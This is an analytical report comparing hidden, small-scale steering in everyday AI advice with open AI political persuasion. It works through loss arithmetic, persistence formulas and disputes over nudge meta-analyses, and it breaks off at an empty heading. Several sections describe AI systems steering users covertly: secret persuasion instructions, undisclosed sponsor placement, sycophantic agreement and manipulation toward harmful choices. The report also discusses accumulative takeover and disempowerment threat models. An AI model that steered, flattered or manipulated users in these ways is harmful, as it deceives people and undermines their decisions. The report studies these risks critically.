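# Small-scale steering in everyday AI advice compared with open political persuasion

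## The two kinds of influence and the claim that compares them

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice as well as facts. An assistant that recommends a product, suggests a remedy or comments on a family argument influences what its user does, and usually the user wants it to. Most research on this influence has looked at political opinion. A separate worry is that slight steering in everyday advice, too small for a user to notice in any one answer, does more harm in total than open political persuasion.

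A hypothetical user asks an AI assistant for advice three times in one week. On Monday she asks which vacuum cleaner to buy for a flat with a dog, and the assistant lists four, describing the first most enthusiastically. On Wednesday, after several bad nights, she asks about sleep, and the answer mentions a supplement before it mentions regular hours. On Saturday she describes a quarrel with her sister, and the assistant agrees that the sister behaved badly. She buys the first vacuum cleaner, tries the supplement and puts off ringing her sister. None of the answers was false, and in a month she will probably have forgotten all of them. On Sunday she also spends ten minutes in a chat where a model openly argues for a candidate in next month's election. She knows what the chat is for, she can argue back or close the window, and if she changes her mind she will know when it happened.

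### Nudges, persuasion and manipulation

Choice architecture is the way options are presented to a chooser, including their order, their wording and what happens if the chooser does nothing. In McKinsey's interview *Much anew about ‘nudging’*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out that every choice has such an architecture. For example, a list of four vacuum cleaners has to start with one of them. A nudge is a change in choice architecture that shifts behaviour without banning any option or changing its cost much, such as putting the fruit at eye level in a cafeteria. The default is the option a person gets by doing nothing. Sunstein gives the example of Swiss households that receive clean energy unless they opt out.

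A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items each user sees. The European Union's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, counts a system as a recommender even if it only determines the order or prominence of information. An assistant that lists products does much the same job but also writes the descriptions.

Some definitions of persuasion are broader than others. In *Persuasion*, a review of field evidence, the economists DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009) define it as a message from a sender who has at least a potential interest in changing the receiver's behaviour, which excludes payments and coercion. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a study from Google DeepMind, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) include any influence directed at a person's beliefs or behaviour, and divide it into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational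 persuasion is open about its goals and offers facts and sound reasons that the other person is free to weigh. Manipulation bypasses that weighing by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. This report is concerned with political persuasion, meaning attempts to change people's votes or their opinions on public issues.

Philosophers disagree about where manipulation begins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes an influential account that defines manipulation as hidden influence, but also notes that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though their targets notice them. Nudges raise a different problem. A surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation can quote a 90% survival rate or a 10% fatality rate, and some evidence suggests that more patients agree when they hear the survival rate. Defenders of nudging reply that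 the surgeon has to put it one way or the other. The entry offers a counterexample in which a man on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into people on a crowded subway car, but still isn't entitled to bump a rival candidate out through the closing doors. Similarly, an AI assistant recommending vacuum cleaners has to list one first, but that does not excuse a company that sells the first place without disclosing it.

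Low-salience steering is influence on a choice that the chooser is unlikely to notice or think important, whether or not anyone intends it. The term is wider than manipulation, and this matters because unintended influence can also do harm. Akbulut and colleagues say manipulation always does "process harm", since it subverts a person's reasoning, but does "outcome harm" only if it succeeds and the change is against the person's interests. An accidental tilt in health advice is not manipulation in their sense, so it does no process harm, but it can still leave a great many people sleeping badly.

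### Salience and subject are separate

The week described above compared hidden everyday influence with open political influence, as most discussion does. The two differ both in whether the user can see the influence and in what it is about.

| | Everyday subject | Political subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Open** | A shop's own assistant recommends the shop's own vacuum cleaner | A model argues for a candidate in a chat that the user knows is meant to persuade |
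| **Hidden** | An assistant puts a sponsor's product first without saying so, or habitually takes the user's side in family quarrels | An assistant slips arguments for a policy into conversations about other things |

Low-salience steering sits mostly in the lower left cell, though it also includes defaults in plain view that nobody thinks worth a second look. The lower right cell includes biased autocomplete, which suggests slanted endings to sentences that a user is writing on a public issue. It also includes the treatment that Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave to some of their 3,160 participants in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. For eight weeks, these people used a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally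 into a conversation. Their attitudes moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread), compared with 0.36 for another group after one open conversation.

So hiding an influence does not by itself make it strong. In this case the covert chatbot often had no chance to persuade, because 40% of the people assigned to it never had a conversation in which basic income came up. Everyday advice is different because the user raises the subject herself.

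### Where a tilt comes from

Advertisers are the obvious source of small-scale steering. They can pay for a place in an AI's answer, and the answer may or may not be labeled as sponsored.

The developer can tilt answers directly through training or the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user types anything. Velez and colleagues describe how, in May 2025, the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. The insertions were clumsy enough that people noticed at once. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) treats the episode as a deliberate change to serve a political agenda and warns that governments can press developers to make such changes. It cites China's rules on AI output and the Trump administration's pressure on American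 companies to remove instructions about diversity.

Outsiders can try to steer an assistant without access to the company. Many assistants search the web before they answer, so a seller or a campaign can publish pages hoping that an assistant will repeat them. The EU's Digital Services Act addresses a similar risk on platforms by requiring the largest ones to consider intentional manipulation of their service, including by fake or automated use.

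Finally, training can produce a tilt that nobody intended. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, note that social media ranking systems built to hold attention can produce harmful patterns unintentionally. For assistants, they point to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. Developers train models partly on people's preferences between answers, which can favour an answer that matches the user's beliefs over a truthful one. This is a plausible source of the remark about the sister. This kind of tilt has no sponsor or campaign behind it for an investigator to find.

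### The claim

The strongest argument that everyday steering matters more than open political persuasion starts with volume. If 100 million people each bring 50 decisions a year to an assistant, and a tilt changes one decision in a hundred, it changes 50 million decisions a year. Human advisers have different biases that partly cancel out, whereas a single model tilts everyone's advice in the same direction. Users do not resist influence they do not notice, and no opponent is paid to expose it. Political persuasion by AI lacks most of these advantages because few people discuss any given political topic with an assistant, and those who enter an openly persuasive chat know that it is meant to persuade them. Akbulut and colleagues allow that low-level harm to individuals could add up to large harm to a society. Whether it does depends on whether small effects persist, cancel out or reinforce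 one another, which can be studied with models of accumulation.

Li and colleagues give a reason to think that such harm could be large and still go unnoticed, which they call the Trajectory Neglect Thesis in an October 2026 paper. A trajectory is a history of use, including the sequence and timing of exchanges, how the system adapts and how the person changes. They argue that people underestimate harms that depend on such histories when safety work prioritizes vivid catastrophes, single outputs and identifiable incidents. In one of their examples, which resembles the quarrel above, someone repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that others cannot be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, plausible and within the rules, but over many sessions the replies make any other interpretation of events harder to consider. Li and colleagues present this as a scenario worth testing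 and do not say that it is common.

They give three reasons for the neglect. The first is salience. A reviewer can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, but a slow change in someone's confidence or willingness to hear other views leaves no such record. The second is attribution. If a person grows more isolated while using an assistant, the assistant may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. The third is measurement. A test of outputs has a clear target and a scoring rule, but a study of changes in people must choose an outcome, a baseline and a duration. Even then, an average can hide harm to a subgroup, and a search through subgroups can produce false findings of harm.

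This supports the claim only in part. Li and colleagues compare accumulative harms with existential threats such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, not with political persuasion. They expressly decline to rank accumulative harms above those threats, and they do not assume that the two are equally severe. Their argument shows why a lack of evidence for gradual harm is weak evidence of safety, but that lack is not evidence of harm either. An advocate who treated it as such would have a claim that no finding could count against. Li and colleagues guard against this by requiring anyone who alleges harm to name the adverse outcome and examine its link to AI use. Showing that the user changed is not enough, since advice is often meant to change people's beliefs and actions.

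### The case for putting politics first

The opposing view is that political influence matters more because it decides who holds power. Argyle (2025), in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, observes that democratic governments depend on persuasion to gain and keep their authority. Buying a poor vacuum cleaner costs one household some money, but a government binds everyone, including people who have never used a chatbot, and writes the rules that assistants and their advertisers must follow. A shift of 1 percentage point in a market also moves only 1% of the sales, while the same shift in a close election can change the result.

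*DeliberationBench* (2026) describes a concern, found on both the right and the left, that models with a clear political bias will shift the balance of support undemocratically. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) warns of the manipulation of public opinion as AI approaches or exceeds human persuasiveness, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that frontier models already surpass expert humans at shifting political attitudes. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* counts persuasion among the technologies that could let small groups or authoritarian leaders entrench their rule. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, one comment in the category for disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale says that such methods could give whoever controls them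 "voting power within democracies".

Much of this concerns what could happen if persuasion reached enough people, and Velez and colleagues found that reaching them is difficult. But the argument does not need persuasion to be likely, because aggregate risk, as used here, includes both the expected harm summed over all people and occasions and the chance of a rare, very large harm. Everyday steering mainly adds to the sum, while the capture of a state mainly matters as a rare disaster. The power argument applies as much to hidden political influence as to open, so it is an argument about subject, while the case for everyday steering relies heavily on salience. Both could be right, in which case the lower right cell of the table would deserve more attention than either side gives it. Article 34 of the Digital Services Act covers both concerns without ranking them. It requires platforms and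 search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess risks to elections, consumer protection, public health and mental well-being.

### Units of measurement

Studies of the two kinds of influence report results in different units. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), people talked through imaginary personal dilemmas with an AI agent. They switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the agent had a hidden aim and in 12.8% when it was neutral, a difference of 29.5 percentage points. The same result can be reported as an odds ratio. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not, so here they are 0.423/0.577 = 0.73 and 0.128/0.872 = 0.15, and the ratio between them is about 5. The change in percentage points that an odds ratio of 5 represents depends on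 the starting rate. From 1%, it is a rise to 4.8%, or under 4 points.

DellaVigna and Gentzkow use a third measure, the persuasion rate, because it puts consumers and voters on one footing. It is the percentage of people who change their behaviour among those who receive a message and would not have acted that way anyway:

f = 100 × (yT − yC)/(eT − eC) × 1/(1 − y0)

T is the treatment group and C is the control group. yT and yC are the shares of each group that take the action being studied, such as voting or buying. eT and eC are the shares that receive the message, and y0 is the share that would act without any message. When y0 has not been observed, researchers use yC instead. The formula comes from a simple model in which the share of each group that acts is the base share plus the share that the message reaches and converts: y = y0 + e × f × (1 − y0), with f as a fraction. Subtracting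 the control group's equation from the treatment group's and solving for f gives the formula.

In their worked example, a mailing raises turnout by only 1 percentage point. Suppose that 10% of the treatment group received the mailer and that 80% of people would have voted anyway. Then f = 100 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.2) = 50%, so the mailer brought out half of the recipients who would not otherwise have voted. If it had reached everybody and worked equally well on them, turnout would have risen by 10 points. The persuasion rate therefore measures a message's strength, and calculating total harm also requires the message's reach. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* shows that the usual calculation often overstates the true causal rate.

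Neither formula helps with a shift on an opinion scale. The open conversation in the study by Velez and colleagues moved people by 0.49 points on a five-point scale. To express this as a vote, the researchers counted support for a basic income of $1,500 a month as a yes and everything else as a no, which gave an effect of 21 percentage points. That figure depends on how many people were already close to supporting the policy. Someone who moves from strong to mild opposition changes the average but still counts as a no. The study also measured stated opinions, not actual votes.

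People's behaviour can change without a matching change in their opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models urge British adults to sign real petitions. In the larger of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points and support for the petition by 0.15 standardized units. Versions of the conversation that changed attitudes more did not reliably collect more signatures, as they should have if opinion drove the signing. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in one experiment and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the other, though with so few conditions a moderate link could have gone undetected. Still, supplying information about the issue changed attitudes more than any other strategy and increased signing the least. Attitudes changed mainly among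 people who did not yet support the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. All eight strategies increased signing, including some that produced no significant change in attitude.

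## How small effects add up, and when they do not

Whether everyday steering outweighs open political persuasion is partly a matter of arithmetic. The yearly loss from a tilt in everyday advice is the product of four quantities:

yearly loss = users × advised decisions per user × shift in choice × loss per shifted choice

The shift in choice is the share of decisions that the tilt changes. The loss per shifted choice is how much worse off the user is with her choice than with the one she would have made without the tilt.

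In an example with invented numbers, 100 million people each ask an assistant about 50 purchases a year. The assistant's tilt towards certain brands changes 2 in every 100 of those purchases, and each change leaves the buyer $3 worse off. Of 5 billion purchases a year, 100 million change, and buyers lose $300 million in total. The average person makes one changed purchase a year and loses $3, which hardly anyone would notice.

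The loss per shifted choice is the hardest of the four quantities to measure and the easiest to forget. If two vacuum cleaners cost the same and clean equally well, buyers lose nothing whether the shift is 2 points or 20, although it affects the manufacturers' sales. If the shift favours the better machine, buyers gain and the loss is negative.

In health advice, by contrast, few of the changed decisions may matter, but those few can matter a lot. Suppose (again with invented numbers) that the same people each ask two health questions a year, that a tilt changes 2 in 100 of the decisions that follow, and that one changed decision in 10,000 delays treatment for a serious illness. That gives 4 million changed decisions and 400 delayed treatments a year, or one delayed treatment for every 500,000 questions. Someone who read several thousand of these conversations would probably not find a single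 delayed treatment.

### A sum and a threshold

The purchases can be compared with a hypothetical election in which 10% of voters talk to a model that argues for candidate A, and the model persuades 3 in 100 of them to switch from candidate B. If half of the voters who talk to the model would have backed A anyway, the persuasion rate is 6% (3 of the other 50). The switchers are 0.3% of all voters, so A gains 0.3 points, B loses 0.3, and the margin moves by 0.6 points.

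If a model persuades 30,000 of 10 million voters to switch from B to A, the margin changes by 60,000 votes. This changes the winner only if B would otherwise have won by less than 60,000. If B would have won by 50,000, A now wins, but if B would have won by 70,000, B still wins. If A was already ahead, the switches only increase A's margin.

Each changed purchase adds $3 to the total loss, whatever other buyers do. Changed votes affect who governs only when there are enough of them to decide the election, which is rare, so an average loss per vote describes hardly any actual election. A better measure is the probability that changed votes decide the election multiplied by the damage if they do.

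For a rough comparison, suppose that B would have won by less than 0.6 points in one election out of 50, and that a government lasts four years. Over that time, the tilt in shopping advice costs $1.2 billion. The persuading model has the same expected cost if putting the wrong candidate in office does $60 billion of damage, or $600 for each of the 100 million users. A needless war could easily cost more than that. Two moderate parties with similar programmes might differ by much less, and voters would disagree about which candidate was the wrong one.

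Even at equal expected cost, the two risks differ. Households lose money on shopping every year, in amounts they can absorb, while the election carries a 1-in-50 chance of $60 billion in damage. Anyone who gives extra weight to very large or irreversible losses will worry more about the election.

Everyday life has thresholds too. Ten slightly one-sided answers about a user's sister may change nothing, but after an eleventh the user and the sister may stop speaking. Some political effects, such as the money donated to a campaign, add up gradually. The right measure depends on the outcome, whatever the subject of the conversation.

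### How much of an effect survives

In the shopping example, the buyer loses her $3 even if she forgets the conversation by evening. But influence on a belief, a habit or a level of trust partly wears off before the next exposure.

Suppose each exposure adds an amount d and a fraction r of the accumulated effect survives until the next exposure. After three exposures the effect is d + rd + r²d, and after n it is d(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r). If r is below 1, the total levels off at d/(1 − r), where each new exposure only replaces what has faded since the last.

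| Exposures | Effect if r = 0.4 | Effect if r = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00d | 1.00d |
| 5 | 1.65d | 4.52d |
| 20 | 1.67d | 12.83d |
| 50 | 1.67d | 18.46d |
| Unlimited | 1.67d | 20.00d |

If 40% of the effect remains at each new exposure (r = 0.4), a lifetime of exposures has little more effect than the first two. If 95% remains (r = 0.95), the total effect eventually approaches 20 times that of a single exposure, but reaching 90% of that total takes 45 exposures. A one-off experiment measures the effect of a single exposure (d) but not r, so it cannot be used to distinguish these cases.

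The value of r also depends on the gap between exposures. If 95% of an effect survives a day, only about 21% survives 30 days. The effect would then build up to 20d in someone who uses an assistant daily, and to about 1.27d in someone who uses it monthly. This strengthens the case that everyday steering matters, since people need advice all year round. But a campaign's effect only has to last until polling day.

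The formula keeps d and r fixed, but in practice they may change. Li and colleagues note that repeating an answer can make it seem more credible, and that a request can become more persuasive once trust has developed, so d could grow. They add that a later response can correct an earlier mistake. Researchers have measured fading in the effects of savings defaults and of AI persuasion on political issues, and such measurements matter more here than a general assumption about repetition.

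The debate over violent video games shows why. Critics have argued that the games' small effects on aggression build up over the years. The meta-analysis *Do longitudinal studies support long-term relationships between aggressive game play and youth aggressive behaviour?* pooled studies that followed young players over time, and it found smaller effects in the studies with longer follow-ups. Either a real effect faded or there was no real effect to begin with, and neither explanation is consistent with effects that build up.

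### Errors that cancel and tilts that do not

Suppose a million shop assistants serve equal numbers of customers, and each is equally likely to be biased for or against a certain brand, typically shifting its share of their sales by 2 percentage points. If the biases are independent, they typically average out to about 2 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.002 points, so the brand's overall share hardly changes. If one AI model with a 2-point bias serves all the same customers, the share shifts by 2 points, however many customers there are.

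The market for AI assistants lies between these cases, since a few models advise very many people. If four models had equal shares of the users and independent 2-point tilts, their average tilt would be about 1 point. But developers may use similar training data and methods. If that gave the tilts a correlation of 0.5, the average would be about 1.6 points, and having four suppliers would offer much less protection than it appears to.

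Independent biases cancel only in the net movement between options, so each buyer's loss remains. If a biased shop assistant talks a customer out of the best vacuum cleaner for her flat, she loses $3, and she does not get it back when another customer is talked out of a different one. In the shopping example, a million independent advisers who each changed 2 purchases in 100 for the worse would also cost buyers $300 million. In the election, advisers with independent biases would move roughly as many voters towards B as towards A and leave the margin almost unchanged. The shared direction of an AI model's tilt therefore matters far more for votes than for buyers' total losses. This weakens one of the arguments for ranking everyday steering above political persuasion and strengthens the worry about a political tilt in a widely used assistant.

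Everyday advice still carries different risks when many people get it from the same AI. A 2-point tilt across a whole market is worth a lot of money to a seller, which gives the seller a reason to seek it. A mistake about one medicine reaches everyone in the same month. Friends who compare the recommendations they received may find that they are all the same and take this as confirmation. But a developer that finds the tilt can correct it for all its users in one update, whereas nobody can correct the advice of a million shop assistants at once.

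### Two classic arguments for small effects

The best-known argument that small risks deserve attention comes from the epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose. In 1985, he distinguished why one person falls ill from why one population has more illness than another, as Dockweiler, Westfeld and Schulenkorf (2026) recount in *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*. The answers can differ. If everyone in a country eats too much salt, that explains a good deal about how many people have strokes, but little about which people have them.

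Risk factors usually follow a bell curve, with most people near the middle. *Combating Disease Mongering* summarises Rose's conclusion that shifting the whole curve could prevent more disease than treating the people at its far end, because the many people at low risk can account for more cases than the few at high risk. For instance, a million people with a risk of 1 in 1,000 would produce 1,000 cases, while 10,000 people with a risk of 1 in 20 would produce 500. Rose also observed that a measure can do a population a lot of good while offering each participant very little, which *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* calls a gap between individual and population benefits. The $3 tilt can likewise do a population a lot of harm while harming each person very little.

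Rose's argument depends on where the cases arise. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that concentrating on a high-risk group can be more efficient when many of the cases come from it. Harm from advice about purchases probably spreads thinly over nearly everyone, but harm from an assistant that agrees too readily may fall mostly on people who are isolated or unwell. If so, an average over all users would be a poor guide to the size of that harm and to the remedy.

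The psychologist Robert Abelson made a statistical case in an article, also from 1985, that the biostatistician James Hanley (2025) has republished with a reply he drafted in 1986. Abelson asked how much of the variation in a single attempt to hit a baseball comes from differences in skill between professional players. He took their average success rate as 0.270, with a standard deviation of 0.025. The variance due to skill is 0.025², or 0.000625, and the total variance of a hit-or-miss outcome is 0.270 × 0.730, or 0.197. Skill therefore explains about a third of 1%. Abelson also asked colleagues and graduate students in psychology at Yale, and the median of their 61 answers was 25%.

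Skill matters in baseball because luck averages out over the hundreds of attempts in a season, leaving the effect of skill. It also matters because a team needs several hits close together to score. Abelson concluded that an effect explaining a tiny share of variance can be important if it is reliably above zero and has enough opportunity to accumulate. He gave the persuasive effects of advertising as a possible case. Hanley saw much less of a paradox, since any single yes-or-no outcome is hard to predict.

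*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* (Berggren and Flake, July 2026) showed that the baseball case is unusual. Abelson predicted hits from a player's long-run rate of hits, so over a long enough period the predictor and the outcome are the same thing. After 1,000 attempts, skill explains about 75% of the differences between players. If 5% of the remaining variance in a single attempt came from some other stable cause, skill would explain only about 6% after 1,000 attempts. An effect can also explain less over time. In one of the paper's illustrations, the variance explained by a predictor falls from 20% to 11% because most of what it captured was temporary.

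This is a strong objection to Abelson, but only part of it applies to the loss model. Explained variance measures how much of the difference between people something accounts for. A tilt that costs every user exactly $3 accounts for none of those differences but still costs $300 million in total. Berggren and Flake make a similar distinction with aspirin. In a well-known result, its correlation with avoiding heart attacks was only 0.034, although it cut the risk by 46%, from 1.71% to 0.93%.

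Their warning about forces that work against accumulation does apply here. People may habituate, as they do to a commercial they have seen too often. They may counteract the effect, for example by returning the vacuum cleaner or reading independent reviews next time. Or they may drift back to their usual state, like someone who is cross with her sister for a week and then calls her after all. A tilt that goes unnoticed is protected only from deliberate resistance. A user can still grow indifferent to an assistant's enthusiasm without knowing that it was selective, or return a machine because it is noisy.

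Anvari, Kievit and colleagues, in *Not all effects are indispensable*, ask researchers to consider amplifying and counteracting mechanisms together before they generalise from a small effect. Primbs, Pennington and colleagues (2022), in *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?*, go further and require either evidence of accumulation or reasoning that evidence could refute. They cite research on the Implicit Association Test, a measure of automatic associations, whose defenders had claimed but not shown that its small effects build up. A claim about AI advice can meet this standard. For example, a year-long trial could disprove the prediction that a tilt will still change 2 purchases in 100 after a year of daily use.

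### From small harms to catastrophe

The harms discussed so far are ones a society can survive. According to two arguments from AI safety research, gradual change could end in an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects. If either argument is right, everyday influence could contribute to a rare disaster as well as to the steady accumulation of small harms.

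*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one. In the accumulative case, many smaller disruptions weaken society's resilience until some event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. In her scenario, set in 2040, manipulation, security failures, surveillance, economic instability and rights violations have been reinforcing one another for years when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, distrust caused by deepfakes hampers the response, and regional conflicts grow into wars.

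It is plausible that AI systems will cause many local disruptions, and that these can spread through connected economies and governments. The premise that damage accumulates faster than people repair it is harder to accept. In the persistence formula, damage that partly heals levels off at d/(1 − r), so a society whose breaking point is above that level never reaches it. Kasirzadeh answers that the capacity for self-correction shrinks as damage builds up. That amounts to r rising over time, and if r reaches 1, damage no longer levels off. This could happen, but her evidence is a thought experiment and analogies with systems such as power grids and financial markets. She leaves it to later research to locate the critical thresholds and build dynamic models of the feedback.

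She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. Interconnection explains why a crisis would spread but not why recovery would be impossible, and connected countries can also help one another. She also considers the objection that the process is too complex to predict, and replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring. This is reasonable as a research programme, but until someone specifies the thresholds, it is hard to say what observation would count against the hypothesis.

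Even if the hypothesis is correct, it gives limited support to the claim about everyday advice. In her scenario, a cyberattack sets off the collapse, and the manipulation is mainly propaganda, deepfakes and disinformation. It does not include everyday advice that steers people towards slightly overpriced vacuum cleaners.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests at present. They do so partly because of deliberate acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought. If AI replaces that work, these systems no longer depend on people, which removes one reason they serve human interests. AI may also pursue the systems' existing bad incentives more effectively. Because each system affects the others, failures spread between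 them until humans can no longer command resources or influence outcomes. In a milder version, which the paper calls relative disempowerment, people stay prosperous but lose their say. In the absolute version, they struggle to meet basic needs.

The premise about human work has some historical support. States that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens' taxes and tend to be less accountable to them. But even those states need human officials and soldiers, so they test only part of the premise. The argument also depends on a forecast that AI will replace most human labour. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes a gradual loss of control in which people lose their jobs and eventually cannot afford to live. This could happen even if AI assistants never tilted a recommendation.

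Kulveit and colleagues argue that systems such as the state and the economy may not restrain each other, because their influence on one another can harm people as easily as protect them. Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to influence both policy and culture. The state could tax AI companies and share out the proceeds, but Kulveit and colleagues add that citizens living on state payments would have lost their leverage as taxpayers, and the state would have gained leverage over them. These arguments show only that checks and balances could fail. Some governments with large revenues of their own, for instance, might still face free elections.

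Everyday advice matters to this argument because it affects consumer choice. When people buy what they want, producers learn what to make. If assistants tilt a growing share of purchases, sales figures carry less information about what people want, and the $3 doesn't include that loss. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues suggest that a person who acts on distorted beliefs, or on values that aren't really hers, may end up in situations that reflect the distortion, and that repeated instances compound. They also expect people to compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before competing with autonomous AI. If such teams are more efficient but their work expresses human values less well, important work could drift away from those values before machines replace anyone. But the drift would have a direction only if many teams shared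 the same distortions, since independent ones would mostly cancel out.

Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that both accounts rely only on feedback that makes things worse and leave out organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did so in the 1830s, and American screenwriters have already gone on strike for rules on AI. Institutions also differ, so the United States, the European Union and China are more likely to follow different paths than to slide into disempowerment together. The objection is slightly too strong against Kasirzadeh, who allows for local recoveries during the decline. Kulveit and colleagues also discuss revolt, but expect AI-powered surveillance and security forces to make it much harder.

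Resistance does not always succeed, and Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. It also depends on people seeing something to object to. A weaver could see the loom that threatened his job, but a user can't see the bias in a slightly tilted list of vacuum cleaners. Jedlička argues, however, that people react to what they believe about a technology as much as to what it does, and that whether the public blames AI for layoffs matters more than whether AI caused them. By the same logic, a single exposed case of hidden steering could turn users against assistants in general, including those that had never misled them.

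## Trials of nudges and defaults

The shopping example assumed that a tilt changes 2 purchases in 100. Hundreds of trials have measured how much small changes in presentation shift people's choices, though they mostly tested things like letters, menus and forms rather than AI advice.

In a nudge trial, researchers randomly assign people to different presentations of the same choice and count how many in each group take a particular action. *Meaningless Means #2* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2022), a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, describes a simple example. Researchers sent "no junk mail" stickers to 800 homes. Of the households that received no message with the sticker, 22% put it up. This rose to 25% with a message explaining how much waste junk mail causes, 29% when the message added that the researchers would check the mailbox in two weeks, and 35% when it also offered a small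 gift.

The researchers assigned the messages to homes at random, so the groups should have been alike in other respects. The 3-point gap between 22% and 25% is a rough estimate of the explanation's effect. With about 200 homes in each group, the margin of error is about 8 points either way, so the explanation may have raised the share by as much as 11 points or lowered it by as much as 5. The researchers would have needed more than 3,000 homes in each group to detect a true 3-point effect reliably.

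### The dispute over the average effect

In a 2022 meta-analysis, Mertens, Herberz, Hahnel and Brosch combined 447 effects of nudges from 212 publications and found an average Cohen's d of 0.43. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. Under a common conversion for yes-or-no choices, an effect of this size would raise the share of users who buy the first vacuum cleaner on a list from 25% to 42%.

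Two groups of critics reanalysed the data and argued that publication bias had inflated this average. Researchers and journals prefer statistically significant results, which makes published effects look larger than they are. In a trial the size of the sticker trial, a gap has to exceed about 8 points to count as significant. Suppose the true effect is 3 points and 50 teams run the trial. About five will get a gap above 8 points by luck. If only those five publish, readers will see an effect more than two and a half times the real one.

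Statisticians have two main ways to correct for publication bias. Selection models estimate how much less often insignificant results are published, then give more weight to the ones that are. When small, imprecise studies report larger effects than big ones, other models extend that trend to a hypothetical study with no sampling error and use its predicted effect as the estimate of the true average.

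Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, combined many models of both kinds and gave the most weight to those that best predicted the data. The average effect fell to 0.04, which would raise the vacuum cleaner's share from 25% to about 26.4%. When they used only the most precise result from each study, the average was 0.11, for a share of about 29%. The title is stronger than these results, because the full data supported an average effect and no average effect about equally, and the most precise results favoured an effect by about 3 to 1.

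The corrected effect also depended on what the nudge changed. It was zero for nudges that changed the information people received, with strong evidence that the true average is zero. For nudges that changed the structure of the choice, including defaults, it was 0.12 in the full data and 0.23 in the most precise results, though both estimates were very uncertain. An assistant's wording is closer to the informational nudges, while the order in which it lists products is closer to the structural ones. An assistant might also tell users what most people do, but *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* pooled 89 studies of such messages about health and found no effect after a similar correction.

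Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022), in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*, applied three other corrections and got averages of −0.01, 0.07 and 0.08. They put more emphasis on how widely the effects vary than on these averages. Even if the average is 0.08, 95% of the effects would lie within 1.00 of it, although publication bias may have produced much of that variation.

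The Data Colada bloggers reject both the original average and the corrected ones. In *Meaningless Means #1*, Joe, Leif and Uri (2022) looked up the studies behind the most extreme effects. The largest effect on food choices, a d of 3.08, came from a cafeteria where customers ate more pasta on days when it served bigger portions. Barbara Rolls, who worked on that study, told the bloggers that it involved no nudge. The most negative effect, −0.24, came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes in a separate section. The researchers had expected this to reduce orders of those dishes, so the effect could equally count as positive. The bloggers also doubt Maier and colleagues' result for financial nudges, an effect of zero with no variation between studies, because it would mean that making one type of car insurance the default has no influence on which type people get.

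This is a good reason not to use any of the averages to predict the effect of a particular tilt. But someone estimating the total effect of thousands of unexamined tilts still needs a typical size, and their estimate will depend on which average they use.

Replication Index's *What is the Effect of Nudging?*, a blog post from September 2026, argues that the near-zero averages depend on the correction models' assumption that true effects follow a symmetric bell curve. Since 91% of the published effects are positive, a curve centred near zero implies many unpublished negative effects. A lopsided distribution, in which most nudges do a little, a few do a lot and hardly any backfire, fits the data equally well. Looking only at the positive side of the curves, the post calculates an average of 0.26 under Maier and colleagues' method and 0.44 under one like Szaszi and colleagues'. A method that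 makes no assumption about negative effects gives 0.37, with an uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.60.

The point about symmetry is sound, but the averages of positive effects are less informative than they look, because nobody who designs a nudge knows in advance that its effect will be positive. Even if true effects had a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.3, the positive ones would average 0.24.

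For harm from AI advice, though, the spread of effects matters as much as the average, because buyers' losses do not cancel out when the advice steers them in opposite directions. A company can also test many versions of an answer and keep the ones that work, which would give it effects at the upper end of the range.

### The complete records of two nudge units

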